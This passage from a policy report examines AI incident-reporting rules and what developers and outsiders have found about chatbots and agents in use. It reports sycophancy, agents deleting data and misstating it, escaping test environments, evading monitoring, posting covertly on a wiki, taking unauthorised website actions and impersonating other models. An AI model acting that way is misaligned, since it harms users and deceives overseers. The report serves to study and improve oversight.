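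| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Least serious event covered | Injury from loss of control or tampering with weights, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to one person, among others | Same as Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who sees the report | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | National authorities | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
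| Exposure data | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Three invented events

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the gaps. In the first, a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself in one conversation. In the second, a coding agent deletes a customer's data and then tells the customer that everything is intact. In the third, a developer finds its chatbot endorsing users' delusions in thousands of conversations, but there is no proof that anyone came to harm.

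| Event | California and New York | EU code of practice | Who else might report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | No report | Report if the user dies or is seriously harmed | The user or his family |
| Deleting data and misstating it | No report | Report only if the harm to property is serious | The customer |
| Endorsing delusions | No report | Probably no report | Probably nobody |

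Even if the user in the first event died, the developer would probably not have to report it in California or New York. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that gives terrible advice has not obviously escaped its developer's control, although neither law defines "loss of control". California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which from July 2027 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. Those reports would not count the conversation in this example, because the safeguard failed.

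The coding agent certainly deceived someone, but the state laws cover deception only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The customer will probably notice the missing data and complain. If the data were about people in the EU, the customer may also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours, because European privacy law treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. In its report, the customer might not say which model deleted the data.

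Cases in which a model endorses a user's delusion are the least likely to reach any authority. Each user sees only their own conversation and may be pleased with it. Only the developer can see the pattern, and it can keep that to itself if no injury has been proven. Waymo's cars raised the same problem when they passed school buses without hitting anything, but cameras on the buses recorded them, so the evidence didn't have to come from Waymo.

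### A public channel with little to put in it

Anyone can report a critical safety incident through the website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the act, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. New York's law has the same wording.

The definition of a reportable incident covers events that an ordinary user can't see, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model tricking its developer's monitors. Problems that users do see, such as a chatbot's harmful advice or an agent's false account of its work, don't qualify. The public reporting channel would be much more useful if people could report any serious harm, even when the developer had no duty to report it.

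Outsiders can more easily check duties that a company has to carry out in public. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group could make this allegation because anyone can see when a public document is missing, whereas nobody outside the company can see when a confidential report is.

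### Which employees does the law protect?

Employees can report problems that the public can't see. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

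The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. Other employees can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but that law is less helpful for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

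SB 53 also limits its protection to employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not by itself have protected any disclosures to METR by the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Adding evaluators whom the company has invited in would be a small change, since the company already trusts them with confidential information.

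The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees.

### Legal protection for researchers

An independent researcher who wants to test a chatbot for dangerous behaviour may have to break the company's terms of service to do it, and so risks a banned account or a lawsuit. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, borrowing from software security, where many companies invite outsiders to report bugs and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. Their proposal has three parts:

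1. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules on how to test.
2. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just security bugs, and give legal protection to researchers who act in good faith.
3. A shared system would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

The third part addresses flaws that affect several developers' models at once, a problem carmakers seldom have. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, so reporting it to only one developer leaves the others exposed.

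Legal protection could give cover to people looking for dangerous information. The rules on testing are meant to prevent this, for example by limiting what a researcher may extract or publish. Someone with bad intentions is also unlikely to wait for permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped to shape SB 53, also considered protection for outside researchers, but the law contains none.

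Such a system would have limits even if every developer joined. A researcher could report that a chatbot endorses delusions when someone prompts it in a certain way, but not how often real users get the same response.

### Confidentiality, privacy and volume

KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after its author had softened it to overcome industry pushback. Developers' worries about wider reporting are reasonable, though some are better founded than others.

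A detailed report of a working attack could help someone repeat it, which is a good reason to delay publication. The California legislature gave this kind of danger as its reason for keeping reports secret. The danger usually shrinks once the company has fixed the flaw, but SB 53 sets no date after which the public may see a report. Anonymised summaries are a weak substitute, because so few companies train frontier models that Cal OES may have to leave out most of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company a summary describes.

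Users' privacy is a stronger objection to handing over conversations than to reporting incidents. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, but a regulator rarely needs the transcript to learn that a fault exists. California's form calls for only a short description.

The hardest problem is the volume of reports. The FAA had trouble handling a few hundred radar alerts. If a chatbot had a billion conversations a day and endorsed a delusion in one of every thousand (invented numbers), a rule requiring a report for each case would produce a million reports a day.

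For common faults, the developer could instead check a random sample of conversations and report how many it checked and how many faults it found. In 100,000 conversations it would expect to find about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. These figures would give the regulator the exposure data that all four sets of rules leave out. The regulator could ask for them for each model version without seeing any conversations. A random sample would still miss very rare faults, so deaths and serious injuries would need individual reports.

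## What have developers and outsiders each found about chatbots and AI agents in use?

The reporting rules don't require chatbot companies to check a random sample of conversations and publish the results, so the public depends on what the companies choose to release and on what users, journalists, lawyers and researchers happen to notice. For a few kinds of behaviour, companies and outsiders have both published findings that can be compared.

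### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had known before the release:

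| Evidence before release | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Experts chatting with the model | Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

OpenAI relied on the tests and the trial. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought its biggest mistake was trusting those results over the experts. He was right about this release, but it is easier to say in hindsight that the experts should have prevailed. Their testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and a company that held back every model someone found slightly odd might never release one.

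The trial had a more basic flaw. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so their approval helped hide how agreeable the model had become. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that once everyone had the GPT-4o update, users complained that the model had become fawning. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected to "absurd, unearned praise" such as "You are divine and chosen".

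The public noticed so quickly partly because ChatGPT had so many users, 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 10,000 complains publicly (an invented rate), a trial of 50,000 people produces five complaints and a full release produces 50,000. People could also compare screenshots online and see that the model was praising everybody, whereas each person in the trial saw only their own conversations.

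The complaints showed that the behaviour existed but not how common it was, and OpenAI's account gives no figure either. Only OpenAI could investigate the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The company had far more conversations to examine than its critics did, but it hadn't been measuring sycophancy in them, and user feedback helped alert it to the problem.

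### How many users are in crisis?

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of a mental-health crisis while using ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted the shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | People in a week |
|---|---|---|
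| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group. No outsider could have produced these estimates, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them when they were bound to lead to alarming headlines.

The numbers are rough because even a small error rate can greatly distort a count of something rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag 560 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The apparent rate would be 0.16 per cent instead of 0.07. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty but gives no error rates. It also warns that later estimates may not be comparable, so a future rise or fall could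 come from a new definition.

These figures describe the users' condition, not how ChatGPT responded to them. OpenAI estimated that its latest model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards, but it didn't say how often the earlier version had fallen short in ordinary use. A 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 10 per cent of responses to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. On deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 per cent, but OpenAI cautions that its test results don't represent normal traffic. Responses are also hard to judge, and the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

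### What lawsuits can prove

Lawsuits describe far fewer people in much more detail. According to an update from OpenAI, a California court has combined mental-health cases involving ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the eight allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users.

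A user or a bereaved family may have months of chatbot conversations to show a court, and the court can order the company to produce internal documents. A lawsuit can therefore establish exactly what the chatbot wrote to one person, and perhaps what the company knew at the time. Lawsuits don't show how often such conversations happen, because lawyers choose their strongest cases and publicity brings them more clients, as it did with the acne drug.

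It is harder to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death than to show what it wrote. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so the fact that someone used it before their death is not evidence that it contributed, though what the chatbot wrote may be. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1 per cent, about 720 more people would die each year, and no count of lawsuits or news stories would reveal the increase.

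The date of an incident can rule out some explanations for it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) dates the incident to 28 March 2025, four weeks before the sycophantic update. If the allegation and the date are correct, the April update can't have been the cause, and withdrawing it didn't solve the whole problem. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

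OpenAI could test causation more directly, because it already tries out new models on some users before releasing them. If it randomly assigned a million users to each of two versions, about 1,500 in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a week, at the rate it estimated. A version that raised this by 10 per cent would produce about 150 more, which is more than chance would usually produce. Such an increase might not mean that the model caused distress, because a more sympathetic model might lead people to reveal distress they already felt.

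### Collecting apparent scheming from public posts

Agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or managing email, cause more visible damage than chatbots do. A user whose files have vanished may well post a screenshot. Three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looked for such posts on X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Their paper, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or operators intend.

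Their search picked out posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest on a nine-point scale, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 5:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 |
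| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

Most of the 698 incidents are fairly weak cases. Of these, 516 scored 5, which allowed for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or doubts about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The total also includes agents that openly ignored an instruction, which is why the study calls its incidents "scheming-related".

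The highest-scoring case is better documented than most. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like the post. This is good evidence that an agent can behave this way without being told to.

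The scoring model agreed with two human reviewers on 52 test posts slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the model rejected more than 99 per cent of the posts it saw, and 52 posts are too few to test such a strict filter. If it wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 500, about 370 of the 895 posts it accepted would be false alarms, and the test would probably have contained no such errors.

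The method also misses whatever users don't notice or don't post. The study found no clear case of a model giving reasons that differed from its actual reasoning, and suggests that such cases may be too subtle for users to spot.

### Are agents getting worse?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so the increase in complaints doesn't account for the whole increase in incidents.

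Neither comparison measures how much people were using agents. If agents did three times as many tasks in the last month (an invented figure) and users were 1.6 times as likely to post a convincing screenshot of a failure, the count would rise almost fivefold even if the agents themselves had not changed. According to the study, greater use or more attention could explain the trend. To find out, someone would need the developers' task counts.

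The centre has continued the work through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls the July figure a record. But the original study found about ten incidents a day in February and March, the same rate as in July. Either the observatory now counts incidents differently, or June was unusually quiet and July returned to the earlier level.

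OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the news may have made people more willing to post about their own agents. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems. The observatory has asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves.

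### What the companies have counted

Developers' totals can be as hard to interpret as outsiders'. In *Scoop* (Axios, September 2026), Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. The figure comes from unnamed sources and combines tests with real use, and successful with failed attempts. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

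A large total is unsurprising when companies run so many tests. Anthropic reported that, in one set of experiments where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce more than 10,000 attempts. The total also depends on what is counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents that it considered serious.

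OpenAI has published figures from its own staff's use of coding agents. Its monitoring produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, according to AI News. It also caught every case that employees had reported, along with others that they hadn't. The employees' reports are a useful check on the monitoring because they provide a second list of cases to compare. They are a weaker check for subtle misbehaviour, since employees tend to report what is easy to notice, and the software may also detect those cases easily. The results also don't carry over directly to customers, who may give agents different tasks and supervise them less.

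METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* brings some of the companies' disclosures together with METR's own tests. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
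| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

In the public documents, Anthropic's models appear to misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, probably because Anthropic described more cases in enough detail for METR to include them. Tesla's count of Level 2 crashes has a similar problem.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't share.

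### The agents on the German wiki

One discovery about AI agents in 2026 came from the edit history of DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents then used it as a private message board for about two months, Fortune (2026) reported. Researchers from a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages and found about 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

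The group published its report on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in research publications. It also said it had already reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

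OpenAI's explanation is plausible for tests that affect nobody else, but much less so when agents write thousands of messages on another person's website. Like the cameras on Austin's school buses, the wiki's edit history provided a record of the AI's behavior that didn't depend on the company running it. It showed what the agents did, but not what instructions they had received or why they chose that site.

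By 9 September, researchers had identified at least 12 more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). This count is a minimum because an agent that only reads a page or enters a private system may leave no public trace.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Discoveries by outsiders had evidently made the company more forthcoming. But the framework is voluntary, and six reports chosen by OpenAI can't show how common the behaviour is.

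### Databases built on the news

The two best-known AI incident databases depend heavily on the press, though such databases might seem a natural place to combine what developers and outsiders know. The AI Incident Database relies on people to research and edit its entries. A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automatically collects and classifies news stories. According to the OECD, the monitor listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards as of November 2026.

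It is reasonable to group related cases into one entry, but this makes the number of entries a poor guide to the number of events. The monitor recorded the nearly 700 cases in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study as a single entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), because one news article described the study. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026) covers all 13 times that Waymo vehicles drove into freeway construction zones. It cites seven press reports, although an editor's note points to Waymo's recall filing as the record of the events.

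The editors' interests also affect what gets into the AI Incident Database. It added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, says he read local coverage of manipulated election videos and then worked backwards through earlier cases. His search preserved incidents that the international press had largely ignored, but, as he says, it doesn't mean that Kosovo has more of them than other countries.

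Press-based databases can also be slow. In February 2026, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop, and both the database and the study of posts on X appear to include this incident. The researchers' search ended in March, but the database didn't add its entry until May or later. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also argue that journalists favour novel and emotional stories, so a coding agent that quietly falsifies a result is unlikely to make the news. Databases are good for finding examples and checking whether anyone has reported a particular failure before.

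### Studying conversations without exposing people

A random sample of conversations would avoid most of these biases, but conversations are more private than crash videos. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software read the conversations. Anthropic, for example, has described a system called Clio in which a model summarises conversations without identifying details and then groups similar summaries. The system drops groups that contain too few people. Staff can learn that many users ask about divorce without learning who they are. However, dropping small groups can also hide rare faults, such as a failure that affected only three people.

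Outsiders have to rely on conversations that users agree to share. WildChat, a public collection, contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access. It includes many conversations in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can work out how often answers contain a given fault. But people who know that others may read their chats will probably leave out their most private troubles, and those who wanted free access may differ from ChatGPT's usual users.

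Posts on X have the opposite bias, since people usually share a chat because something remarkable happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed the names of the people who posted and used only language models that don't keep the material for training. They used screenshots as well as links to whole chats, which users can't alter. Users can fake screenshots, but screenshots also capture agents that work outside a chat window.

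### Do the lessons from cars, aircraft and drugs carry over?

When a robotaxi passes a school bus, the bus driver and children can see it, and a camera may record it. A conversation with a chatbot usually has only one human witness, who may not realise that anything is wrong. In one case from X, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. The user eventually challenged it, but many people never check a false answer.

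| System | Can outsiders see the event? | Does the person affected notice? | Does the operator's or developer's own record show the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Often | Usually, if there is a crash | Usually |
| Airliner | Controllers can, on radar | Crews miss some of their own errors | Usually |
| Drug | Rarely | Often, but they may not suspect the drug | Only if someone reports it |
| Chatbot | Only if the user shares the chat | Often not | Seldom, if the harm comes later |
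| Agent | Sometimes, if it acts on a public website | Often, once files are missing or a task fails | Often, if the log includes its actions |

Chatbots therefore have more in common with drugs than with cars, while agents are somewhere in between. But reports about drugs have a large advantage, because a drug normally keeps the same formula for years, whereas the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it prominently, so someone who complained that week might not have known the model had changed. Unless the complaint includes an exact time or a version number, an analyst can't tell which model it concerns.

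The count gets more complicated when several products share a model, which may answer questions in a chat app, write code in another company's software and run a customer's email agent. If each company counts only its own complaints, a fault in the model may look like several small, unrelated problems. An analyst who adds all the complaints together may blame the model for one product's badly written instructions. Users also can't always say which model they used. In another case from X, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours.

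The use of chatbots and agents can be recorded more fully than the use of drugs. A chatbot's developer may have logs of every conversation, including the uneventful ones, much as an airline has data from every flight, whereas no drug company has a recording of every patient. The developer can later search those logs for a fault that nobody had thought of at the time. After the April update, for instance, OpenAI could have scored a sample of older conversations to find out when the sycophancy began and how common it was.

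The developer doesn't always have the log. A business customer may keep its agents' records to itself, and the developer may receive no data when people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. In those cases, whoever runs the system is the better source, and the developer may report no incidents because it can't see them.

Even a complete log of a conversation doesn't show whether the user later stopped taking a medicine, quit a job or went to hospital. The FDA's Sentinel system can use insurance claims to track what happens to patients after they take a drug. Researchers could do something similar for chatbots by asking a large sample of users for permission to link their conversations to their medical records.
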